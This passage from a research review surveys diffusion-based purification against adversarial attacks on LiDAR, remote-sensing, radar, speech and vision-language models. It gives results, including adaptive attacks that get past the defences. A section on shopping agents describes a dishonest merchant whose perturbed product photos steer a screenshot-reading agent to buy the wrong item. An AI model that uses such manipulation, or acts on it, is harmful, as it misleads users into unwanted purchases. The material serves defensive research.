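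A purifier that makes each sensor's data more realistic could leave such attacks untouched, because a group of points shaped like a car is already realistic. The same problem arises when an attacker generates an entire scene, which, like a generated photograph, has no clean original to recover. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards range images that a segmentation network mislabels, and reports that these images can stay statistically close to real scans.

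There is little evidence on purification for combined sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a broad survey, lists a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany that moderates the inputs to a multi-sensor 3D detector, but most of the survey's other entries on such detectors are attacks. Purifying each sensor's data separately could create new disagreements between the sensors, for example if the camera's purifier removes an object that the LiDAR's purifier keeps.

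### Overhead images

Overhead images are closer to the photographs on which researchers developed diffusion purification. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, trained one diffusion model for each of four datasets. Their purifier, UAD-RS, uses each dataset's model against every attack on that dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Task |
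|---|---|---|
| UC Merced (UCM) | 2,100 overhead images, 256 × 256 pixels | Choose one of 21 types of land use |
| AID | 10,000 aerial images, 600 × 600 pixels | Choose one of 30 types of scene |
| Vaihingen | 33 large aerial images | Label each pixel with one of six types of land cover |
| Zurich Summer | 20 satellite images | Label each pixel with one of eight types of land use |

The Vaihingen and Zurich tests used near-infrared, red and green channels, so all four datasets had only three channels, like ordinary colour photographs. The results therefore provide little evidence about satellite sensors that record dozens of bands.

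UAD-RS chooses the noise level as follows.

1. Purify 100 attacked images at each of twelve noise levels, from 10 to 120 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps.
2. Run the purified images through the feature-extracting part of the model to be protected.
3. Compare their features with those of clean training images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) formula.
4. Use the noise level with the closest match for all the remaining images.

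The printed algorithm selects the largest distance, which contradicts this aim and is probably a misprint. The diffusion model needs no attacked images for training, but this procedure needs a sample of them to set the noise level. A deployed system may receive clean images mixed with several kinds of attack, and its operators would not know which images to include in the sample. FID is also an uncertain guide, since Liu and Wei found that a lower FID did not reliably mean higher robustness. The features used here at least come from the protected model, so they should be more relevant to its decisions.

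Yu and colleagues tested seven attacks. Five used the target model's gradients, while Mixcut and Mixup used a different model and relied on the perturbations transferring to the target. The table gives accuracy on UCM with a ResNet-18 classifier, which scored 96.38% on clean images without a purifier. PSGAN and TGDN are earlier purifiers that need attacked images for training.

| Attack | No defence | PSGAN | TGDN | UAD-RS |
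|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 33.90% | 84.10% | 71.14% | 78.00% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.00% | 38.76% | 63.43% | 66.48% |
| C&W | 0.00% | 40.19% | 64.10% | 66.86% |
| Jitter | 6.28% | 80.19% | 74.76% | 80.48% |
| Mixcut | 8.28% | 33.14% | 50.38% | 54.19% |
| Mixup | 3.62% | 25.90% | 46.19% | 48.95% |
| TPGD | 35.81% | 67.03% | 72.95% | 75.52% |

UAD-RS did best against six of the seven attacks, though it was only about three points ahead of TGDN in several cases. On AID, PSGAN did better than UAD-RS against five of the seven with the same classifier. The main advantage of UAD-RS is that it performs fairly consistently without training on a particular attack.

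The accuracy losses that remained after purification were large, given that the attacks were not designed to get past the purifier. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under such attacks was about the same as on clean images. In Yu and colleagues' tests, accuracy under the Mixup attack was only about half the undefended model's clean accuracy. The perturbations may have been harder to remove, or purification may have destroyed details that the classifier needed. Yu and colleagues reported clean accuracy only without the purifier, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

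UAD-RS also helped networks that label every pixel. On the Vaihingen images, the C&W attack lowered the share of pixels that PSPNet labelled correctly from 83.59% to 59.22%, and purification raised it to 77.81%. On the Zurich images, the attack lowered it from 75.75% to 56.55%, and purification raised it to 66.97%. But under the Mixup attack, purification lowered PSPNet's Zurich result slightly, from 54.88% to 53.12%. Yu and colleagues suggest that very bright pixels, which are common in the Zurich images, lead to uneven denoising.

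The comparison with TGDN on the Zurich images is unreliable. TGDN's results there look like a copying error because they are identical to its Vaihingen results, and one of them, 80.85%, is higher than the undefended network's 75.75% on clean images.

The diffusion model also needs to be trained on images similar to those it will purify. When Yu and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on UCM to purify AID images, accuracy was between 3 and 21 points lower than with a model trained on AID. Both datasets show overhead scenes, so even a fairly small change of source can weaken the defence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that UAD-RS is slower than purifiers that process an image once, but they give no running times.

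A later paper, *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), combines diffusion purification with a second stage that drops vulnerable feature channels inside the classifier. Like PCLD, the method is meant to stop leftover perturbations from growing as they pass through the network. The paper reports better robustness on UCM and AID.

### Radar and thermal cameras

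Published defences for radar often use smaller generative or denoising networks instead of diffusion models. *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) combines adversarial training, a denoising network and a detector that looks for anomalies after classification. It applies them to range profiles, which record how strongly a target reflects radar at each distance. On 6,000 measured samples of three types of air target, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and increased processing time by less than 20%. These drawbacks are small enough for practical use, but the combined result doesn't show how much the denoising network contributed.

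*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) rebuilds SAR images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It uses the points that reflect radar most strongly as a guide, because attacks change their arrangement less than they change the image's visual features. On MSTAR, a standard set of SAR images of military vehicles, accuracy was over 90% under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones.

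Diffusion models can repair radar data damaged by ordinary interference. *Radar Echo Image Restoration with UNet and a Diffusion Model* first reconstructs the overall structure of an image with a conventional network and then adds detail with a diffusion model. Under strong simulated jamming, the method raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 2.1 decibels on average and lowered LPIPS by 48%. The jamming was not designed to fool a classifier or the restoration network, so this test does not show whether the method works against adversarial attacks.

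*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) studies attacks on the radio signal itself. A purifier for radar images would have to remove whatever pattern such an attack leaves in the image after the radar processes the signal.

For thermal cameras, the closest evidence concerns patches. The 2025 journal version of *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* extends the DIFFender defence to infrared patches. Little published evidence exists on purifying small perturbations spread across a whole thermal image.

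The table lists the main results by sensor. Arrows show the change from no defence to the defended system under the same attack.

| Sensor data | Attack | Defence | Result | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D points, single objects | ℓ∞ PGD, digital | PointDP (Sun and colleagues) | Mostly 0% → 77.1% accuracy | Yes, but with approximate gradients |
| 3D points, single objects | ℓ∞ PGD, digital | PCLD (Gülşen and colleagues) | 2.4% → 72.8% accuracy | No |
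| LiDAR, city streets | PGD on range images, digital | DU-AP (Gkillas and colleagues) | 0.417 → 0.575 mean IoU | No |
| LiDAR, demonstration vehicle | PGD on range images, digital | DU-AP (Gkillas and colleagues) | 0.325 → 0.401 mean IoU | No |
| Overhead images, UCM | C&W, digital | UAD-RS (Yu and colleagues) | 0.00% → 66.86% accuracy | No |
| Aerial images, Vaihingen | C&W, digital | UAD-RS (Yu and colleagues) | 59.22% → 77.81% of pixels correct | No |
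| Radar range profiles | FGSM, PGD and transferred perturbations | Adversarial training, denoising and detection (Shen and colleagues) | Attack success reduced to 9.2% | Unclear |
| SAR images, MSTAR | Weak and stronger perturbations | Variational autoencoder guided by radar reflections | Over 90% and over 60% accuracy | Unclear |

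## Does purification work on sound?

Purification can protect models that process speech, at least against attacks that don't account for the purifier. Researchers have tested it on models that recognise spoken commands, transcribe sentences, verify a speaker's identity or detect computer-generated voices. These tasks depend on different properties of a recording, so a purifier that suits one can harm another. For example, a purifier can preserve the words, which are all that transcription needs, but alter the vocal characteristics needed to verify the speaker.

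### How sound differs from pictures

A digital recording, or waveform, is a list of air-pressure readings on a scale from −1 to 1, typically 16,000 per second for speech. Many models first convert it to a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The conversion applies a Fourier transform to short, overlapping stretches of sound. The transform also gives each cell a phase, which is needed to turn the grid back into sound, but the spectrogram leaves it out. A Mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands that follow human hearing more closely.

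A perturbation should be hard to hear, so the budgets are small. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker change each reading in the waveform by up to 0.002, or 0.1% of the full range, compared with about 3% for the usual image budget of 8/255. Researchers also measure audibility by the signal-to-noise ratio. At 30 decibels, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation.

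### The equal error rate

A speaker verifier scores how similar a new recording is to an earlier one of the person the speaker claims to be, and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected. If a verifier accepts 25 of 2,000 impostors and rejects 25 of 2,000 genuine speakers, its EER is 1.25%. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%, and an attack can push it higher by making impostors score above genuine speakers.

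Fake-speech detectors are also measured by equal error rate (EER), with fake recordings in place of impostors. The EER can understate the harm from an attack because researchers choose a new threshold after the attack, while a system in use keeps its old one. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, report an attack that got 73.2% of fake recordings past the RawGAT-ST detector, even though the detector's EER under the same attack was only 21.04%.

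### Noising and denoising speech

Wu and colleagues adapted DiffPure to sound in 2023. Their purifier, AudioPure, works on the waveform and uses three of a diffusion model's 200 steps. On recordings of spoken digits, it lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 97%. Under 100 steps of adaptive PGD, accuracy was 84%, compared with 1% without a defence and 71% with adversarial training.

The attack used the adjoint method, which greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on images, so 84% is probably too high. Wu and colleagues also certified a version of AudioPure with randomised smoothing. Changing all 16,000 readings of a one-second clip by 0.002 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.253. At a radius of 0.25, which covers nearly all the attacks in the test, certified accuracy was 40%. The certified version uses much more noise, so the true robust accuracy of ordinary AudioPure could be well above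 40%.

The best amount of noise depended on the attack, as it does for images. With one step of noise, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 94% at a budget of 0.002 but 0% at 0.016. With five steps of noise, accuracy was 84% at the smaller budget and 69% at the larger one.

Wu and colleagues also tried an image diffusion model on the Mel spectrogram. Clean accuracy rose to 99%, but robust accuracy fell to 71% under the ℓ∞ attack and 49% under an ℓ2 attack. They suggest robust accuracy fell because a spectrogram holds less information than the waveform. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) also purifies the waveform, before a speech recognition model transcribes it.

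In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) returned to spectrograms to clean whole sentences. They argue that perturbations affect some frequencies more than others, and that transcription depends mostly on the low ones.

1. Cut the spectrogram into squares of 256 × 256 cells.
2. Noise and denoise each square three times, with 56, 40 and 40 steps.
3. Take frequencies below 2 kHz from the first result, 2 to 4 kHz from the second and the rest from the third.
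4. Combine the pieces with the phase of the attacked recording, and apply an ordinary noise-reduction program.

The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections a transcript needs, divided by the length of the correct text. After purification, it averaged about 0.1 under one attack and 0.05 under another. Neither attack was adapted to the purifier. Guo and colleagues also chose the step counts using the same kind of attacked recordings they then used for the comparison, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

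### Is the denoising necessary?

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested which stage of AudioPure protects a speaker verifier. They attacked the ECAPA-TDNN verifier with a 50-step method similar to PGD, which raised its equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of noising and denoising lowered the EER to 3.85%. Without the denoising, the EER was 4.05% and the defence ran about eleven times faster. Slightly shrinking the waveform without adding noise left the EER at 69.35%. With three steps, noise alone gave a lower EER than the full purifier, 5.95% compared with 7.00%.

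Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the noise, and built a purifier that learns what noise to add. For a recording x, it outputs

x̂ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · [λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · z],

where u(x) is a noise pattern that a network chooses for that recording, z is random noise and λ is 0.7. (The printed formula scales u to a total length of 1, which would make it negligible beside z. The measured sound quality suggests that the real program uses a stronger u.)

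The network trains on pairs of clean and attacked recordings while the verifier stays unchanged. Each purified copy adds max(0, 0.9 − s) to the loss, where s is the verifier's similarity score for the purified copy and the clean original. Unlike AudioPure, this method needs adversarial examples for training. But a network trained against one verifier also protected three others, whose equal error rates under attack were between 0.70% and 2.90%.

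The table compares the learned noise with other defences on 4,000 verification trials. The real-time factor is processing time divided by the length of the recording. DAP is an earlier diffusion purifier from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023). "Plain noise" is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Defence | Clean EER | EER, attack on the verifier only | EER, adaptive attack | Real-time factor |
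|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | – | 0.072 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 0.050 |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 0.006 |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 0.014 |

When the attacker ignored the defence, plain noise worked as well as any other method in the table. Learning the noise helped mainly by reducing mistakes on clean speech.

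Plain noise gave almost no useful protection against the adaptive attack, with an EER of 41.60%, while AudioPure's EER was 10.40%, which complicates the conclusion about denoising. Either the denoising removes part of the perturbation, or passing gradients through the denoiser makes the attack less effective. Bai and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over random draws. This averaging matters a great deal for random image purifiers, so all the adaptive results may understate the error rates.

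### How researchers judge fidelity

Purified speech can differ from the original in how it sounds, in whether people can understand it, or only in its exact waveform. Bai and colleagues used several measures:

- The scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR) compares waveforms. It is 10 · log₁₀(‖ax‖² / ‖ax − x̂‖²), where a is the volume adjustment that best fits the original x to the purified x̂.
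- PESQ estimates how listeners would rate the sound quality, by comparing the recording with the original.
- STOI estimates how intelligible the speech is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A predicted mean opinion score estimates listeners' ratings without using the original.
- The word error rate counts a transcription model's mistakes.

By most of these measures, purification did more damage than the attack, as it often does with images. The attacked recordings had an SI-SDR of 34.70 decibels and a PESQ score of 3.775. AudioPure lowered these to 12.49 decibels and 1.442, and raised the word error rate from 4.69% to 8.64%.

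AudioPure's scores were also nearly identical to those of plain noise, whose SI-SDR was 12.42 decibels. The denoiser therefore seems to have removed very little of the noise, which makes hindered gradients the more likely explanation for AudioPure's advantage under the adaptive attack. Bai and colleagues used AudioPure's published diffusion model on speech from online videos, whereas Wu and colleagues had mainly tested it on spoken digits. A denoiser suited to the recordings might have contributed more, so the finding that most of the benefit comes from the added noise may not extend to other diffusion purifiers.

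Bai and colleagues trained a second diffusion model to remove their learned noise. This raised SI-SDR to 21.14 decibels and PESQ to 3.591, but the EER under attack also rose slightly, from 4.45% to 5.45%. On clean audiobook recordings, the second model also gave much better PESQ scores than the learned noise alone, but transcription became less accurate, with the word error rate rising from 3.14% to 4.83%.

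### Rebuilding hidden parts of a spectrogram

Masking and inpainting also have a counterpart in sound. In 2025, Bai, Chen and colleagues, in *MDD*, hid random squares of 16 × 16 cells in a Mel spectrogram and trained a diffusion model to restore them. The forward process mixes the spectrogram x with its masked version x_m and some noise:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · (x_m + 0.1 · ε).

The model also receives a transcript of the speech and uses it to predict what the hidden cells should contain. A second network turns the rebuilt spectrogram into a waveform. Training needs no attacked recordings.

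| Share of the spectrogram hidden | Clean EER | EER under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 1.4% | 73.2% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement came from rebuilding the recording, which cut the equal error rate under attack to 19.2% even with nothing masked. The masks are placed at random, so they do not locate the perturbation. Masking everything left only the transcript to rebuild from, which records the words but not the speaker's voice, so the verifier did no better than guessing.

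MDD is better at detecting attacks than at removing them. It compares the verifier's score before and after purification and reports an attack if the score changes too much. With 10% hidden, it caught 96.9% of attacks while raising false alarms on 5% of clean recordings. These attacks were not designed to evade MDD, and an attacker might also target the speech recogniser that supplies the transcript.

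The published comparison with DAP does not reliably show which purifier is better. DAP had a clean EER of 31.2% in the MDD tests, where the researchers retrained it under the same limited conditions as their own model, but 1.65% in the group's 2026 paper.

### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Fake speech poses a special problem because the detector relies on faint traces that speech generators leave behind. A diffusion model trained on natural speech may treat these traces as noise and remove them, which would help the attacker. Kayhan and Yan therefore trained their diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech. They also purify strongly only when they suspect an attack:

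1. Run the detector on the recording v to get a score s(v), which is higher for speech that seems genuine.
2. Purify a copy lightly and score it too. The gap is d = s(v) − s(v̂).
3. Compare d with η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on unattacked recordings and γ sets how cautious the gate is.
4. If d is above η, purify the original recording strongly and use the new score. Otherwise, keep the first score.

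The gate works because light purification tends to undo part of an attack, sharply lowering the attacked recording's score, but barely changes the score of an unattacked recording. Each attacked EER in the table is an average over three attacks designed without accounting for the defence. "Fixed strength" means the same purifier was applied at the same strength to every recording.

| Detector | No defence: clean / attacked | Fixed strength: clean / attacked | Gated: clean / attacked |
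|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.17% / 52.6% | 4.11% / 8.4% | 1.83% / 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.25% / 22.7% | 3.17% / 8.1% | 1.67% / 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.17% / 48.7% | 4.50% / 25.2% | 2.83% / 18.8% |

In a separate test on AASIST, Kayhan and Yan showed that purification can damage the cues. When they raised the fixed strength from 160 to 280 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps, the clean EER rose from 1.90% to 6.30%. The EER under an ℓ∞ attack also rose, from 20.80% to 24.40%, although more noise should hide more of the perturbation. With the gate and the same 280 steps, the clean EER was 2.30% and the EER under attack was 9.30%, largely because most genuine recordings skipped the strong purification.

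The gate was much less reliable against an attacker who knew about it. When Kayhan and Yan attacked it using BPDA and gradients averaged over eight random draws, it flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, down from over 90%. The EER was 25.00% for AASIST and 13.33% for RawGAT-ST. Rounding the waveform's values gave AASIST a lower EER, 16.67%, though with 120 fake recordings the margins of error are several percentage points.

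A stronger attack could probably do more damage. To pass the gate unpurified, a fake recording needs s(v) above the detector's threshold τ and a gap of at most η, which together imply

s(v̂) ≥ τ − η.

The perturbation therefore has to survive only the light purification. BPDA doesn't account for how that purification responds to changes in the recording, so it does little to help the attacker keep the gap small. Exact gradients through the light purification would help, and they would take far less computation than gradients through the strong one.

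The gate also saves time. On one workstation graphics card, the defence took 8 to 15 seconds on average for an unattacked recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one. That may be acceptable for checking a stored recording, but it is too slow to screen a live phone call.

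## Does purification protect vision-language models that read pages and text?

Purification can stop many attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but it can also blur the small text they need to read. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model combines the embedding with a written instruction to produce an answer. Developers also use these models as agents that act on screenshots, for example by choosing a product in an online shop.

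A shopping agent's choice may depend on a small part of the screen. The test page in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) measures 960 × 540 pixels and shows five products in a row, each covering 6.7% of the page. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) considers a dishonest merchant who can upload any picture of their own product but can't change the shop's code or a competitor's pictures. The merchant wants the agent to buy the product even though it doesn't meet the user's criteria. The attack assumes knowledge of the page layout, so the paper presents it as a controlled benchmark rather than a claim about real shops.

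### Light purification and a noise-tolerant model

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, proposed DiffPure-VLM, which runs DiffPure at a low noise level and passes the result to a model fine-tuned on noisy images. After 50 of the 1,000 diffusion steps, the difference between the purified image and the clean original looked much like Gaussian noise. They measured this partly by kurtosis,

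E[((X − μ) / σ)⁴],

which reflects how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a bell curve. They reasoned that a model that tolerates random noise should also tolerate what purification leaves behind.

However, kurtosis does not depend on where in the image each value occurs, so pixel changes can follow a bell curve and still line up with a classifier's weights, as in the earlier linear example. The embeddings provide better support, since the embedding of a clean image with random noise was closer to the purified image's embedding than to the attacked image's.

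Fine-tuning also affected performance on ordinary tasks. On MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, random noise lowered the InternVL2-8B model's score from 59.9 to 54.4. Noise lowered the fine-tuned version's score by less, but that version scored lower than the original on both clean images (56.2) and noisy ones (52.5). Fine-tuning raised MiniGPT-4's score on noisy images from 24.0 to 27.3. Wang and colleagues mainly tested images designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and they report that DiffPure-VLM removed most of the images' effect.

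DiffPure-VLM shrinks every image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model accepts, and enlarges it after purification. Wang and colleagues warn that this may introduce artefacts.

### Adding noise until the embedding settles

In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce DiffCAP, which chooses a noise level for each image. DiffCAP compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

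1. Compute the image's embedding with CLIP.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 and compute the embedding again.
3. Stop if the last two embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.96. Otherwise, repeat step 2.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They added noise to both until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable, then used the average score of the clean images as the threshold.

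The DiffCAP paper supports the rule with a theorem based on randomised smoothing. If a classifier recognises noisy copies of the clean image reliably enough, it will also recognise the attacked image once there is enough noise. But the theorem assumes this reliability at every noise level, including the highest, where almost nothing of the picture remains. It also requires far more noise than DiffCAP uses. For a 224 × 224 image with every value changed by 2/255, and a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies, the theorem's formula gives a noise level of about 0.45, whereas DiffCAP usually stopped well below 0.075.

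The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The attacks were not adapted to the defence. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

| Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 27.2% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 29.0% | 28.9% |

With either diffusion purifier, DiffPure or DiffCAP, the model was about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, but purification made it much less accurate on clean images. DiffPure lost 44% of the model's correct answers on TextVQA, compared with about 10% on VQAv2, which has more general questions about images. DiffCAP used less noise than DiffPure, which preserved more text and cut the purification time from about 2.3 to 1.1 seconds per image. Its output was also closer to the clean image, with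 a peak signal-to-noise ratio about 4 to 5 decibels higher than DiffPure's.

Fu and colleagues also attacked DiffCAP with BPDA, averaging gradients over three random draws. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy on TextVQA fell only from 25.1% to 21.7%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also stayed above 80% under BPDA but fell to between 40% and 50% under attacks that used exact gradients.

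### Testing purifiers on full-size pages

Lin and colleagues tested several purifiers on two tasks, using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In one task, the agent answered TextVQA questions. In the other, it saw a 960 × 540 shop page with five product cards, each showing a photo, number, price and rating, and had to pick the product named in the search box.

The attacks used a budget of 8/255 for perturbations that are hard to see and 64/255 for clearly visible ones. The perturbation covered the whole TextVQA photograph or the photo of one wrong product on the shop page. Two people could still identify the products at the larger budget, so a correct choice remained possible.

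The purifiers processed each page in overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and blended them back together, so the page kept its full resolution. To compare defences fairly, Lin and colleagues matched how much each one reduced performance on clean inputs. For each simple transformation, such as JPEG compression, they chose the setting with the largest reduction that did not exceed the purifier's.

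Most tests of Divide-and-Conquer used a version with four denoising steps instead of the original 200. Both versions add noise at level 0.4 inside an attention mask and 0.2 outside it.

### What resizing does to text

Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points when Lin and colleagues shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels before purifying it, but by only 4.0 points at full resolution. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, shrinking reduces a 20-pixel letter to five pixels wide, and no denoiser can reliably recover which letter it was. Shrinking affected product photos less. On shop pages, Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points with resizing and 3.0 points without it.

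The figure of 4.0 depends on a majority vote over 20 purifications. A single purification lost about 10.8 points on average. Purification is random, so different runs spoiled different answers, and the vote corrected many of them. Each run took 1.41 seconds, so 20 in sequence would take about 28 seconds per photograph.

Resizing also lowered the score of a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 58.8 points. But purifying at full resolution still lowered it by 26.5 points, so avoiding resizing doesn't guarantee a small drop on clean text inputs.

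### Perturbations that survive a website

Websites often shrink and compress the pictures that sellers upload, which can destroy a perturbation before the agent sees it. Lin and colleagues therefore "hardened" some perturbations by optimising them to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Without a defence, their five ordinary low-frequency perturbations steered the agent to the wrong product on 41 of 60 pages, but on only two after simulated website processing. Three hardened perturbations succeeded on 37 pages before processing and 31 after.

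The table gives results on shop pages at 64/255. The first two robust accuracies are for attacks that ignore the defence. "Full bank" means the worst result on each page over all eight perturbations.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Hardened attacks | Full bank | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3.0 | 40.0% | 36.7% | – |
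| Random noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% | 30.0% | – |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 30.0% | 10.0% (20 pages) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 30.0% (20 pages) |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 85.0% | 87.5% | 57.5% |

Divide-and-Conquer scored 85.0% against hardened attacks, 45 points above the best simple transformation with a matched loss on clean inputs. Its score on the full bank was higher, which should not happen because the bank includes the hardened attacks, but random draws probably explain the difference. Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% but lost 7.5 points on clean inputs.

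The advantage held up in larger tests. On 273 new pages, Divide-and-Conquer scored 83.2% against the full bank, and the best simple transformation scored 44.0%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores against hardened attacks were 78.3% and 28.3%. With the original model, the gap was smaller (90.8% and 68.3%) when the photos first went through the simulated website, because that processing had already weakened the attack.

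DiffCAP hardly helped against these visible perturbations. It did better at 8/255, raising accuracy on 126 TextVQA photographs from 22.8% to 60.6%, but SSNI reached 84.7% and Divide-and-Conquer 87.6%. Also at 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 scored 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, and 57.1% when the attacker had also prepared for qualities down to 10.

### Does it help to estimate where and how much to purify?

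The attention mask does not explain Divide-and-Conquer's success. Removing it lowered robust accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, a change within the margin of error. On the 273 new pages, the difference was 1.6 points, also within the margin of error. A fixed noise level of 0.2 over the whole page did about as well as either version.

Estimating the noise level from the input worked less well than fixing it in advance. SSNI, which adds more noise to inputs that look less like clean data, scored 56.7% on the full bank, while a fixed level of 0.175 scored 75.0% with the same loss on clean inputs. SSNI failed because its estimator barely distinguished low-frequency perturbations from ordinary image content. On the tiles covering the attacked photo, the perturbations raised the estimated noise level by only about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793.

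Varying the noise between tiles still seems to have helped SSNI, but not enough to make up for its low average noise level. That average was 0.048 on attacked pages, and applying it everywhere gave only 33.3%.

Purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent relied heavily on those photos. When Lin and colleagues blanked the photo of the requested product, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Attacks on TextVQA photographs similarly depended on the letters. Perturbing only the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while perturbing an equal area elsewhere succeeded on one of 21.

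### Attackers who know the purifier

The adaptive attack computed exact gradients through the denoiser for 60 steps, averaging over two random draws at each step. It lowered Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy from 87.5% to 57.5%, and JPEG's from 40.0% to 8.3%. The attacker also knew the exact page the agent would see, which a real merchant might not know.

Even so, Divide-and-Conquer's 57.5% accuracy in the main test is only an upper bound. Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart in a check on 20 pages. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell by another 15 points, so the original attack had not reached its full strength. Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points, but it started this check at 97.5%, far above its accuracy in the main test. The check is therefore weak evidence of how much further a stronger attack could reduce the main result.

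More noise outside the mask seemed to help. Raising the noise level there from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under the adaptive attack to 80.8%, though with 60 pages the 95% interval runs from 70.8% to 90.0%. The loss in clean accuracy also grew, from 3.0 to 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues did not report results for the longer attack on this version.

### Purifying every screenshot

Cutting Divide-and-Conquer from its original 200 steps to four reduced the time for one purification of a shop page from 45.57 seconds to 1.05 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Robust accuracy on the full bank was almost the same, at 88.3% with 200 steps and 87.5% with four. Each decision combined four random draws, which would take about three minutes with 200 steps and four seconds with four steps if run in sequence.

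Lin and colleagues tested only single decisions, but an agent may need to read many screenshots to finish a task. If purification had a 3% chance of spoiling each decision, independently of the others, an agent would make ten decisions without such an error about 74% of the time. Real agents might correct some mistakes, but acting on one mistake might also make later ones more likely.
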